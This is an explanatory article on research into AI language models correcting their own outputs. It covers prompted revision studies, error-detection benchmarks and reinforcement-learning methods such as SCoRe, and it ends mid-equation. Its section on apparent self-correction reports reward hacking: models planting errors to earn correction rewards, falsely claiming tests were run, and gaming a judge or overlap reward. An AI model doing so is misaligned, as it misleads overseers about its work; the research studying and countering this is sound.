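# How AI systems are trained to check and correct their own outputs

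## What does it mean for an AI system to correct itself?

An AI model corrects itself when it revises its own output and removes an error. Most research on self-correction concerns language models, which take in a text and assign a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Software picks one of the likely continuations, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this a few hundred times to produce an answer. This procedure never changes earlier text, so a mistake in the second line of a calculation stays there, and the rest of the answer builds on it unless a later passage corrects it.

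Much of the early research asked a finished model to look at its answer again. *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the results as contradictory. Developers now also train models to check and revise their answers. This adds a difficulty, because training can improve the answers or only make the text read like careful work.

### Produce, judge, revise

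Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, divide self-correction into an initial response, feedback on it, and a refinement that uses the feedback. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, give an example. A number n leaves remainder 2 on division by 7, and the problem asks for the remainder of (n+2)(n+4)(n+6). The model correctly reduced this to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but wrongly gave the remainder as 1. In their standard follow-up message, the researchers told the model that there might be an error, but not whether there was one. On its second attempt, the model replaced the 8 with a 1 before multiplying, got 24, and gave the right remainder, 3.

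In that case, the model rewrote its solution without first writing a critique, so the judging stage left no separate record. Kamoi and colleagues call this direct refinement. Other systems write out the critique, and some check each step of an argument before starting the next.

All of them rely on the generation–verification gap, the degree to which judging an output is easier or more reliable than producing a good one. Judging is clearly easier in some tasks, such as making 24 out of four given numbers, where finding a way takes a search but checking a proposed one takes a line of arithmetic. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that, for the models in their survey, only certain tasks with exceptionally easy checking offer this advantage.

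A model can go through this loop in use or in training. In use, its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) don't change. The critique and the revision exist only in the text of one conversation, and the next conversation starts from the same model. Training uses the judgements to adjust the weights, so the model behaves differently on later problems.

After training, a model often has to correct itself without the means of checking answers that its trainers had. Kumar and colleagues compared answers with a key during training, but the finished model had no key and had to work out for itself whether its first attempt contained a mistake. Correcting an output without outside information about whether or where it is wrong is called intrinsic self-correction.

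### How training changes a model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. The same policy may write ten different solutions if it is given one problem ten times, and training changes how likely it is to write each one.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to correct itself by imitation. Trainers collect example texts, such as wrong drafts followed by good revisions, and adjust the model's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to each successive word in them. The method doesn't test whether the model's own revisions fix its mistakes.

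In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own outputs, and each one gets a score, called the reward. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) follows a common recipe in which the policy writes a group of outputs for the same problem. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the spread of the rewards. The update then makes above-average outputs more likely and below-average ones less likely. If two of eight outputs are right, and a right one earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each right output gets a strong push up and each wrong one a weaker push down. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

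Left alone, this procedure can carry the policy a long way from its starting point, into odd text that happens to score well. Trainers therefore often subtract a penalty. Kumar and colleagues maximise the average of

r − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward, π is the policy, π_ref is a fixed reference model, typically a copy of the policy from before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, one takes outputs from the current policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. An output that has become four times as likely contributes ln 4, about 1.39, so with β at 0.1 the penalty for that output is about 0.14 points of reward. A change to the policy is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty. Because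 the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, it slows the learning of good habits as much as bad ones.

### Where the judgement comes from

The least expensive way to judge a model's output is to prompt the same model to assess it. This adds no new evidence, and the model may favour its own work. In a study reported by Communications of the ACM, Liangming Pan of the University of Arizona and colleagues found such a bias in all six models they tested, and it grew with further rounds of revision. Revision often improved the wording but not the quality of the answer.

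The evaluator can also be a separate learned model. It is called a reward model when trainers use its score directly as the reward, and a verifier when it judges whether an output is correct. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert's (2025) textbook of the same name covers, the reward model typically learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs. It can then score millions of outputs that no person will read, but it also learns any mistakes in those choices.

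Rule-checkers test an output against stated rules. Many are ordinary programs that run a piece of code against its tests or compare a number with the answer key; others are models that apply written criteria. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) writes that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, a learned judge teaches taste, and a program teaches judgement. The last claim holds only as far as the program's tests go, because the policy receives no penalty for a bug that no test covers.

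Finally, a person can judge directly, which is slow and expensive, and gets harder as the work outgrows what the person can follow.

Training signals also differ in whether the judge waits for a result. An outcome reward depends on the result, such as a matching final answer or passed tests. An approval signal depends on whether an overseer judges an output or action to be good, without waiting for its result. Suppose a model proposes a change to a company's billing software. Under an outcome reward, the trainers install the change in a test system and score what happens. Under an approval signal, an engineer reads the proposal and scores it without installing it. The outcome reward can favour a change that works for reasons the engineer would have objected to, while the approval signal gives no credit for a good idea that the engineer fails to recognise. A person or a machine can provide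 either kind of signal.

### Counting what a revision does

Kumar and colleagues measure a model's accuracy at its first and second attempts, and break the change down into the share of all problems whose answers went from wrong to right and the share whose answers went from right to wrong. Before any training in self-correction, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of their mathematics problems at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second. Its answers went from wrong to right on 4.6% of the problems and from right to wrong on 15.8%.

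A model can revise many of its answers and still become less accurate. In a hypothetical case, a model answers 100 problems, gets 80 right, and then reviews all of its answers.

| First answer | Second answer | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 68 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 10 |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 2 |

The model changed 30 answers during its review, and its score dropped from 80 to 76. Someone who looked only at the 8 answers it corrected would think the review had worked.

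Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, adds two rates that explain the loss. The harm rate is the share of initially right answers that revision spoils, here 12 of 80, or 15%. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it repairs, here 8 of 20, or 40%. The net change is then

(1 − first accuracy) × recovery rate − first accuracy × harm rate

or 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.80 × 0.15 = −0.04. The recovery rate is well over twice the harm rate, and the model still loses, because it has four times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to repair. A weaker model with the same two rates and only 40 right answers at the start would climb to 58. At these rates the break-even point is a first accuracy of about 73%.

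Zhang measured two real models that differ in much this way. Llama-3.1-8B initially answered 17% of school arithmetic problems correctly, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B initially answered 89% of yes-or-no reading questions correctly. Each model then corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. The larger model changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

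A model that accepts every challenge can also have a high recovery rate. Abbasloo and Cheng challenged models' answers with both sound and unsound arguments. When the model was wrong and the challenger right, Gemma-2 9B ended on the right answer 93.2% of the time. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, it ended on the right answer only 25.1% of the time. A model that always gave in would produce similar results, so the two rates should be interpreted together.

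A model can introduce fewer errors when it has better evidence to check its output against. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) covers models that correct drafts of transcribed speech. When a model corrected its own transcripts from the text alone, it introduced errors into 12.8% to 31.9% of the error-free drafts, depending on the collection. In one case, it changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". When it also had the recording, it introduced errors into 1.0% to 2.6% of them. It fixed slightly fewer errors too, so part of the improvement came from making fewer changes.

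### Apparent self-correction and reward hacking

Apparent self-correction is output that looks like checking or revising but does not make the result more accurate or the report more truthful. Researchers can identify it by comparing answers before and after the apparent correction, without deciding whether a model "really" reflects. *Med-REFL* (2025), on medical reasoning, measures how often the final answer changes after the model rethinks and how often a change repairs an initial error. A model that expresses doubt at length but almost always reaffirms its mistakes scores low on the first measure, while one that changes its answers freely but makes new mistakes scores low on the second.

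A single case gives little evidence of whether a model really checks its answers, because a real check of a correct answer would also find nothing wrong. Better evidence comes from many problems, including some the model first answered wrongly. The model's account of its checks also matters. If it says "I have run the tests" when no tests ran, the self-correction is only apparent, even if the code is correct.

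Training can produce this behaviour through reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without achieving what the designers meant the reward to measure. Verma trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. The model earned points for correct answers and separate points for answers that overlapped with the retrieved passages, whether or not they were right. It lost points for wasteful or malformed searches. Between the 500th and the 1,000th training step of one run, the training score rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly right answers on separate test questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%.

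Suppose an evaluator rewards self-correction by reading a transcript and giving a point if the model found and fixed an error. One model makes an unintended error and fixes it, while another has learned to make the same error on purpose and then fix it. If the two transcripts are identical, any score computed from the text alone must be identical too. A third model claims to find an error that doesn't exist and replaces a right answer with a wrong one. It may also earn the point if its explanation is fluent and the evaluator has no answer key.

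Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a judge's verdicts can drift from the truth when it has no answer key. A model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and trained on those verdicts. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed near 0.20. When Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key instead, the pass rate did not outpace accuracy, so the verdicts were the cause. The set-up was extreme because it suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep accuracy low, and the gap was far smaller when the model could reason. Something similar can happen without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model writes and scores essays over repeated rounds of revision, and the sign of reward hacking is that its scores diverge from human readers' scores.

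Checking final answers against an answer key would catch the third model above, but not the second, whose final answer is right. Rewarding a model for correcting flawed first answers encourages it to give worse first answers, and Abbasloo and Cheng report seeing that exploit in their own code. In their method, the model answers, argues against its answer, and then settles on a final one. A right final answer earns one point, or two if both the first answer and the opposing one were wrong. A right first answer earns a separate point. Smaller terms aside, a model that is right throughout earns two points, and one that starts wrong and recovers earns at most two, so planting an error earns no extra points. They also checked that first-answer accuracy did not fall during training. A model that refused good corrections would pass that check, and they penalise that behaviour separately.

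## Can a model find and fix its own mistakes without outside help?

Two methods from March 2023 reported large gains from asking a finished model to revise its own work.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a single model to write a draft, criticise it in specific terms, and rewrite it to follow the criticism, with a separate prompt for each step. Earlier drafts and criticisms stay in the prompt, and the loop runs at most four times. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, criticised it as slow, and rewrote it around the formula n(n+1)/2. Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 points on average.

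Almost none of that gain came from mathematics. GPT-4's revised dialogue replies scored 74.6 for preference, against 25.4 for its first drafts, but its accuracy on school arithmetic rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT gave the feedback "everything looks good" on 94% of its own arithmetic answers. About a quarter of those answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

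In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model attempted a task several times. After a failure, it wrote a note on what went wrong, and the note went into the prompt for the next attempt. Scores rose by 22 points on household tasks in a text game, 20 points on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and up to 11 points on programming. In the game, a simple rule flagged a failure when the model repeated actions or took too many. In programming, the model ran tests it had written itself. For the Wikipedia questions, the software told the model whether its answer matched the correct one.

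### What happens without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much comparing answers with an answer key contributes to self-correction. Their models answered a question, reviewed the answer, and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the answer was right. GPT-3.5's accuracy then rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

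Stopping once the answer is right makes the harm rate zero, so accuracy can't fall. Even random guessing does well under this rule. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that made up to two random guesses among the untried options would fix half of the wrong answers. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, less than two points below GPT-3.5.

Without the answer key, accuracy dropped. After one round of self-correction, GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% on GSM8K and 38.1% on CommonSenseQA. On GSM8K, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and Llama-2 from 62.0% to 43.5%. These two models were tested on samples of 200 problems, so GPT-4's drop amounts to eight problems and Llama-2's to 37. Huang and colleagues think the large drop on CommonSenseQA happened because its wrong options are often relevant to the question, so a model asked to look for problems in its answer tends to switch to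 one of them. The wording of the request mattered a good deal. When the prompt only asked Llama-2 to verify its answer and explain, it scored 58.0% on GSM8K, still below its original 62.0%.

Some of the gains in *Self-Refine* came from clearer instructions rather than self-correction. On one of its tasks, writing a sentence that contains up to 30 given words, ChatGPT's score rose from 44.0 to 67.0 over seven model calls. Huang and colleagues found that the feedback prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did. When they put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 in a single call, and revising then lowered the score to 75.1.

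Kamoi and colleagues found the same faults across the literature. Several studies, including *Reflexion*, had used correct answers during revision. In *Self-Refine*, some example answers in the first prompts had wrong labels, while the revision prompts were sound. Other methods let the model use a search engine only when revising, although it could have searched before answering. The survey concluded that no major study had shown a prompted model correcting itself under fair conditions in general tasks. The exceptions include tasks whose answers can be checked in parts. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name with a separate question, which is easier than producing the list.

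### Spending the same effort on fresh attempts

A revision requires extra model calls, which a user could instead use for new attempts at the problem. The usual way to combine these attempts is a majority vote, which researchers call self-consistency. It doesn't require the model to recognise a good answer or find a mistake. If a model gets a certain yes-or-no problem right 60% of the time, the majority of three independent attempts is right 65% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 73% of the time.

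A revision method that beats a single attempt may still waste model calls. Huang and colleagues showed this with a debate method, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. They ran the comparison on the full GSM8K test set.

| Responses used | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

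The debate scored more than six points higher than a single answer, which scored 76.7%, but it used nine responses to do so. A vote over nine responses scored five points higher than the debate. The debate's second round did not improve its score.

Voting only works with answers that can be counted, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, and it lowers the chance of a correct answer on problems where the model's most common answer is wrong. Revision could in principle solve such problems, because a critique might turn up something that all the fresh attempts miss. But a study has to compare revision with voting to show that this happens, and many of the studies that Kamoi and colleagues surveyed did not. The number of responses is also only a rough measure of the computation used, since a critique may be much longer than an answer.

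### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

To correct itself deliberately, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the mistake, and repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and fixing mistakes separately. The models they tested had trouble mainly with finding them. Several of the best models of the time generally struggled to find logical mistakes in model-written solutions, even when the mistakes were unambiguous. When the researchers gave a model the true location of the mistake and had it continue from there, its results improved on all five reasoning tasks.

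*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to find the first wrong step in a student's solution, even when they are given the reference solution.

In one of Zhang's runs, OLMo-3-7B completely failed to detect its own mistakes. It solved 533 of 1,319 arithmetic problems, then had to decide whether to keep or change each answer. It decided to keep 869 answers and gave no clear decision on another 432, which the software also kept. It fixed none of its 786 errors, and its accuracy did not change.

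Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured the steps for three older models on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Li tested each model only on its own incorrect solutions.

| Model | First accuracy | Errors | Detected | Repaired unaided | Repaired with a hint | Repaired within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
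| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired nearly three times as many errors as it detected. A model that solves the problem again may get it right without noticing that the first solution was wrong, so not every correction requires all three steps. The detection figures are also less informative than they look, because Li showed the models only wrong solutions in this test, and a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%.

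Each model's hint was its own guess about where its mistake was. GPT-3.5 and Claude repaired fewer errors with hints than without. Li writes that hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek repaired eight errors with a hint and five without. Tyen and colleagues supplied the true locations and saw improvement. A bad guess probably sends the model to the wrong place.

### Do stronger models repair fewer of their errors?

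Li's main claim is an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which the most accurate model, DeepSeek, corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, misreading the problem or choosing the wrong approach, while weaker models make arithmetic mistakes that they can catch on a second look.

The evidence for the paradox in unaided repair comes from very few cases. DeepSeek repaired 5 of 30 errors, and three more repairs would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. Li's 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek runs from 6% to 35% and contains the whole interval for GPT-3.5. After three rounds, the difference is much larger and the intervals don't overlap.

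Deeper errors are still a doubtful explanation. The models labelled their own errors, and a model that can't find its mistakes is unreliable at classifying them. The labels don't fit the explanation either. Claude labelled most of its errors as set-up or logic errors and only 37% as calculation errors, yet it had the highest rate of fixing errors without help.

A simpler explanation is that the strong model's remaining errors are on harder problems. For example, two models might each attempt 400 ordinary problems and 100 hard ones, and on each kind of problem a second attempt is exactly as likely to succeed as a first. The weaker model solves 70% of the ordinary problems and 10% of the hard ones. It makes 210 errors, 120 of them on ordinary problems, and a second attempt fixes 93, or 44%. The stronger model solves all of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hard ones. Its 80 errors are all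 on hard problems, and a second attempt fixes 16, or 20%. Neither model has any skill at self-correction, yet the stronger one fixes less than half as large a share of its errors, despite being better at both kinds of problem.

Li's data can't distinguish between the two explanations, because each model had a different set of errors to correct. A fairer test would use problems that both models got wrong and measure how often a fresh attempt succeeds. If fresh attempts succeed as often as revisions, seeing the old answer doesn't help.

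The pattern isn't universal. Zhang tested two models on the full GSM8K test set. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B got 79.5% of the problems right at first and repaired 48.1% of its errors, while the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B repaired 35.0%. Here the stronger model repaired a larger share of its errors, though this comparison is also loose because Zhang's procedures varied between models.

### The same error, from the user or from the model

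When a model leaves an error alone, it may not know better, or it may know better and fail to use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by presenting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, such as 3 for 1 + 1, and the model replies. In the other, the wrong answer stands at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui compares how often the model reaches the right answer in each case:

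blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its "own" error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when the same errors appear in its own reply instead of the user's message. A model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message, but only 28 in its own reply, has a blind spot of 65%. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 openly available models, none of them trained for long reasoning. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, also had large blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

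Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, which reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" helped less. With "Wait", DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost matching that of DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained for reasoning. The models evidently already had much of the ability to correct these errors.

The likely reason is the models' training data. In five common collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "hmm" that signal a change of mind. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical text contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 texts from one of these two collections, almost none of them mathematical, and its blind spot fell by 76.0% across the three test sets, two of which are mathematical. The examples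 therefore seem to have taught the model a habit of correcting itself rather than mathematics.

These numbers show only how models handle errors they did not make. In the easiest of the three test sets, Tsui altered simple answers, for instance by making them one too high. In the second, GPT-4.1 wrote faulty steps into solutions of GSM8K problems, and in the third, the faulty solutions came from other language models. A model's own mistakes are different because it finds them plausible. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made and not corrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. That is a lower bound on the share they could have caught in their own replies, but they missed about nine in ten even when the mistakes seemed to be someone else's. For mistakes that models make themselves, failing to recognise the error looks like the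 bigger problem.

The tests also contained no correct answers, so "Wait" could not make a right answer wrong. In ordinary use most answers may be right, and the word might lead the model to change some of them to wrong ones, as the review prompts did in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The blind spot also concerns errors in a reply the model is still writing. *Self-Refine* and similar methods put the finished draft into a new prompt, which is closer to Tsui's user condition, and their models still missed most of their arithmetic errors.

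### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, look for the cause in the way errors grow as a model writes. The model's internal state is a long list of numbers that changes with each word. An error disturbs this state, and every further step stretches or shrinks the disturbance. Petrova and Vejsiu multiply the effects of all the steps into one operator and take its spectral radius ρ, roughly the factor by which repeated use of the operator stretches a disturbance in the long run. Their first theorem states that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1. Their second concerns a word such as "Wait", which pushes the state by a relative amount κ between 0 and 1. The push is supposed to restore correction exactly when

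κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The two theorems conflict. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold for κ is zero or negative, so any word that moves the state at all should remove the blind spot completely. But Tsui found that some words work better than others and that even "Wait" leaves about a tenth of the blind spot. When ρ is 0.5, a word needs a push κ of more than one third, although by the first theorem there is no blind spot to remove. The problem begins in the proof, where the calculation gives κ below the threshold as the condition for correction, but the authors then reverse the inequality.

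Petrova and Vejsiu also assume that a user's error enters as fixed text, while the model's own error disturbs its state. But in Tsui's experiment, the experimenter inserted both errors as fixed text. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions match measured blind spots with a typical error of 3.2%, but their theorem gives only a yes-or-no result, so it can't predict a rate. Tsui's explanation, that the blind spot comes from training data, has better support because changing the data changed the blind spot.

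### Broader and newer tests

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, came to a more hopeful conclusion than Huang and colleagues. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, covers 11 correction methods and seven sets of questions. Averaged over the models, *Self-Refine* raised accuracy by 5.3 points on GSM8K, 6.7 on harder mathematics and 22.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But *Reflexion* without outside tools lowered accuracy on five of the six sets they tried it on, including by 18.8 points on GSM8K.

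The largest gain, on GPQA, is the least convincing because the models' first answers were right only 18.6% of the time. Blind guessing would score about 25%, since GPQA questions normally have four options. Something was probably wrong with the first prompt or with the way the software read the answers, and a second pass could fix that without any better reasoning. Zhang's large gain for Llama-3.1-8B is suspect for the same reason. The model started at 17% on GSM8K, but Tie and colleagues measured 81.6% for it on a sample from the same test set, before any correction.

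CorrectBench doesn't include majority voting among its baselines, so it can't show that revision is the best use of the extra model calls. In the benchmark's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a method in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions. This led it to correct 40.8% of its wrong answers and change 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision raises overall accuracy only when the model's initial accuracy is below about 84%. Models with built-in reasoning gained little from most of the added correction methods.

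By 2026 researchers had stronger models to test. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) included Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which improved slightly on every task. Its score rose from 97% to 100% on logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a formula, and from 80.9% to 82.3% on hard reasoning questions with open answers. On a multiple-choice set of expert questions, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of about one point.

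Weaker models gained far more on the logic puzzles. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. To check a proposed solution to these puzzles, a model only has to go through the formula clause by clause. Across the different kinds of reasoning question, the gain also tended to be larger where answers were easier to verify, though other language models rated how easy that was. In a word game with no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse. Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single first attempt, so the gains from revision may be smaller than those from taking a vote among several attempts.

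More rounds of revision don't reliably help. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) had six models revise their answers up to five times. With free-form answers, most of the improvement came in the first round or two, and later rounds increasingly turned right answers into wrong ones. With multiple-choice questions, the models seldom changed their answers, even when they were wrong.

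Zhang's September 2026 survey of 29 open models found that revising every answer once lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on yes-or-no reading questions. Zhang also tested a small classifier that uses the first answer to determine whether to request a revision. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 80.8% before revision, 72.3% when it revised every answer, and 86.0% with the classifier. On a causal reasoning test, however, Qwen3-Coder stayed at 56.1% with the classifier, whereas revising every answer raised its accuracy to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory. The classifier also had help that the models did not, because it was trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

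## How is a model trained to revise its answers?

Prompted models miss most of their own mistakes, so developers have tried to train them to do better. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of repaired answers. Kumar and colleagues tried two versions of this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, using MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Neither version taught the model to repair many more of its errors.

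### Imitating repairs

In the first version, STaR, the model attempted each problem twice. The researchers kept the transcripts that went from a wrong answer to a right one, fine-tuned the model on them, and ran this cycle three times. In the second version, Pair-SFT, they built the examples themselves by placing a right solution after a wrong one, as if it were the correction. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave right answers unchanged. The last two columns of the table below show shares of all problems.

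| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the plain STaR training examples started with a right answer, and the trained model changed more right answers to wrong ones than it had before training. Pair-SFT gave the best result, with accuracy rising 1.8 points from the first attempt to the second. It hardly increased the number of wrong answers corrected, and nearly all of its benefit came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. When examples with right answers in both attempts were added to the training data, the model changed no answers from wrong to right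 or from right to wrong.

Kumar and colleagues also measured the edit distance between the first and second solutions, which is the number of small changes needed to turn one into the other, as a share of their total length. The untrained model sometimes rewrote much of its solution, while the fine-tuned models often changed nothing. This is behaviour collapse, in which the model gives its best answer first and then changes little or nothing. Imitation probably encourages it, because when a repair alters only a few lines, copying the first solution predicts most of the second well.

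Imitation also suffers from distribution shift. The training examples contain the original model's mistakes, but fine-tuning changes the model, so it starts making different ones. Kumar and colleagues found that during training, the Pair-SFT model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's first attempts, even on new problems, but worse at correcting its own current attempts.

The same thing happened with code. After Pair-SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. But when the fine-tuned model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. Skill at repairing other models' errors is therefore weak evidence that a model can repair its own.

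### Two ways to earn the same reward

Reinforcement learning removes the distribution shift, because the model practises on its own current mistakes, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. Kumar and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning with two attempts per problem and rewarded a correct second answer. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answers.

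Suppose a model gets one point for a correct final answer to a training problem. It gets the same point whether it corrects a mistake or solves the problem on the first try and repeats its solution. Only the habit of correcting mistakes helps with a new problem that the model gets wrong at first. But a large model can learn to solve its training problems on the first try, which leaves it no mistakes to correct.

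A second cause may be that the untrained model's revisions spoiled more answers than they fixed, so repeating the first answer would have raised its second-attempt accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying is also much easier to learn than finding errors. Once a model always copies, its transcripts contain no successful corrections for training to reinforce.

### SCoRe, step by step

Kumar and colleagues designed their own method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), to avoid both problems. It has two stages. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second attempts are right, and 0 if they are wrong. Stage one maximises the average of

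r₂ − β₂ · KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref)

Here π₁ is the policy's distribution over first attempts, and π_ref is the same distribution for the original model. Only the second attempt is rewarded, and the penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model therefore keeps making its old mistakes, and the reward can rise only if it gets better at correcting them in the second attempt. A much weaker penalty, with weight β₁, applies to both attempts throughout training. For mathematics, β₂ was 0.1 and β₁ was 0.01.

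Stage two rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

- first attempt: r₁
- second attempt: r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

The bonus is α when a wrong answer becomes right, −α when a right answer becomes wrong, and zero otherwise. Kumar and colleagues set α to 10.

The purpose of the bonus is easier to see with a smaller value of α, such as 2. Suppose policy A scores 50% on first attempts and 60% on second attempts, while policy B scores 60% on both. Without the bonus, A earns 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 points per problem and B earns 1.2. With the bonus, A earns 1.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.3 and B still earns 1.2. A now earns more because it improves on its first attempts, although its final answers are no better than B's and its first answers are worse.

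On MATH, the trained model scored 60.0% on first attempts and 64.4% on second attempts. It corrected 5.8% of all answers and changed 1.4% from right to wrong. Revision lowered the untrained model's score by 11.2 points but raised the trained model's by 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of this, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The trained model had fewer wrong first answers to correct, but the share it corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%. The share of right first answers it spoiled fell much further, from 30% to about 2%.

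The code results are better evidence that a model can learn to correct itself. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short programming tasks and tested it on another, HumanEval. Revision raised the model's score from 53.7% to 56.7% before training, and from 52.4% to 64.6% after. The share of tasks that went from wrong to right almost doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%, though HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so this is an increase from 13 tasks to 25.

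SCoRe also did well against majority voting, a comparison that many studies of prompted revision left out. With 32 solutions per mathematics problem, a vote over independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the solutions as fresh attempts and the other half to correct them raised it by 10.5 points. With more than two attempts in a row, accuracy rose slightly further and then levelled off.

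They then removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| No stage one | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of stage two | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| Reward for a single attempt only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

Training on single attempts produced the best first answers, but revision made them worse. The evidence for the separate parts of SCoRe is weaker because the differences are small. On the 500-problem test set, the bonus accounts for nine more correct answers at the second attempt, and stage one accounts for 15.

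### What the bonus pays for

The rewards for the two attempts add up to

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂

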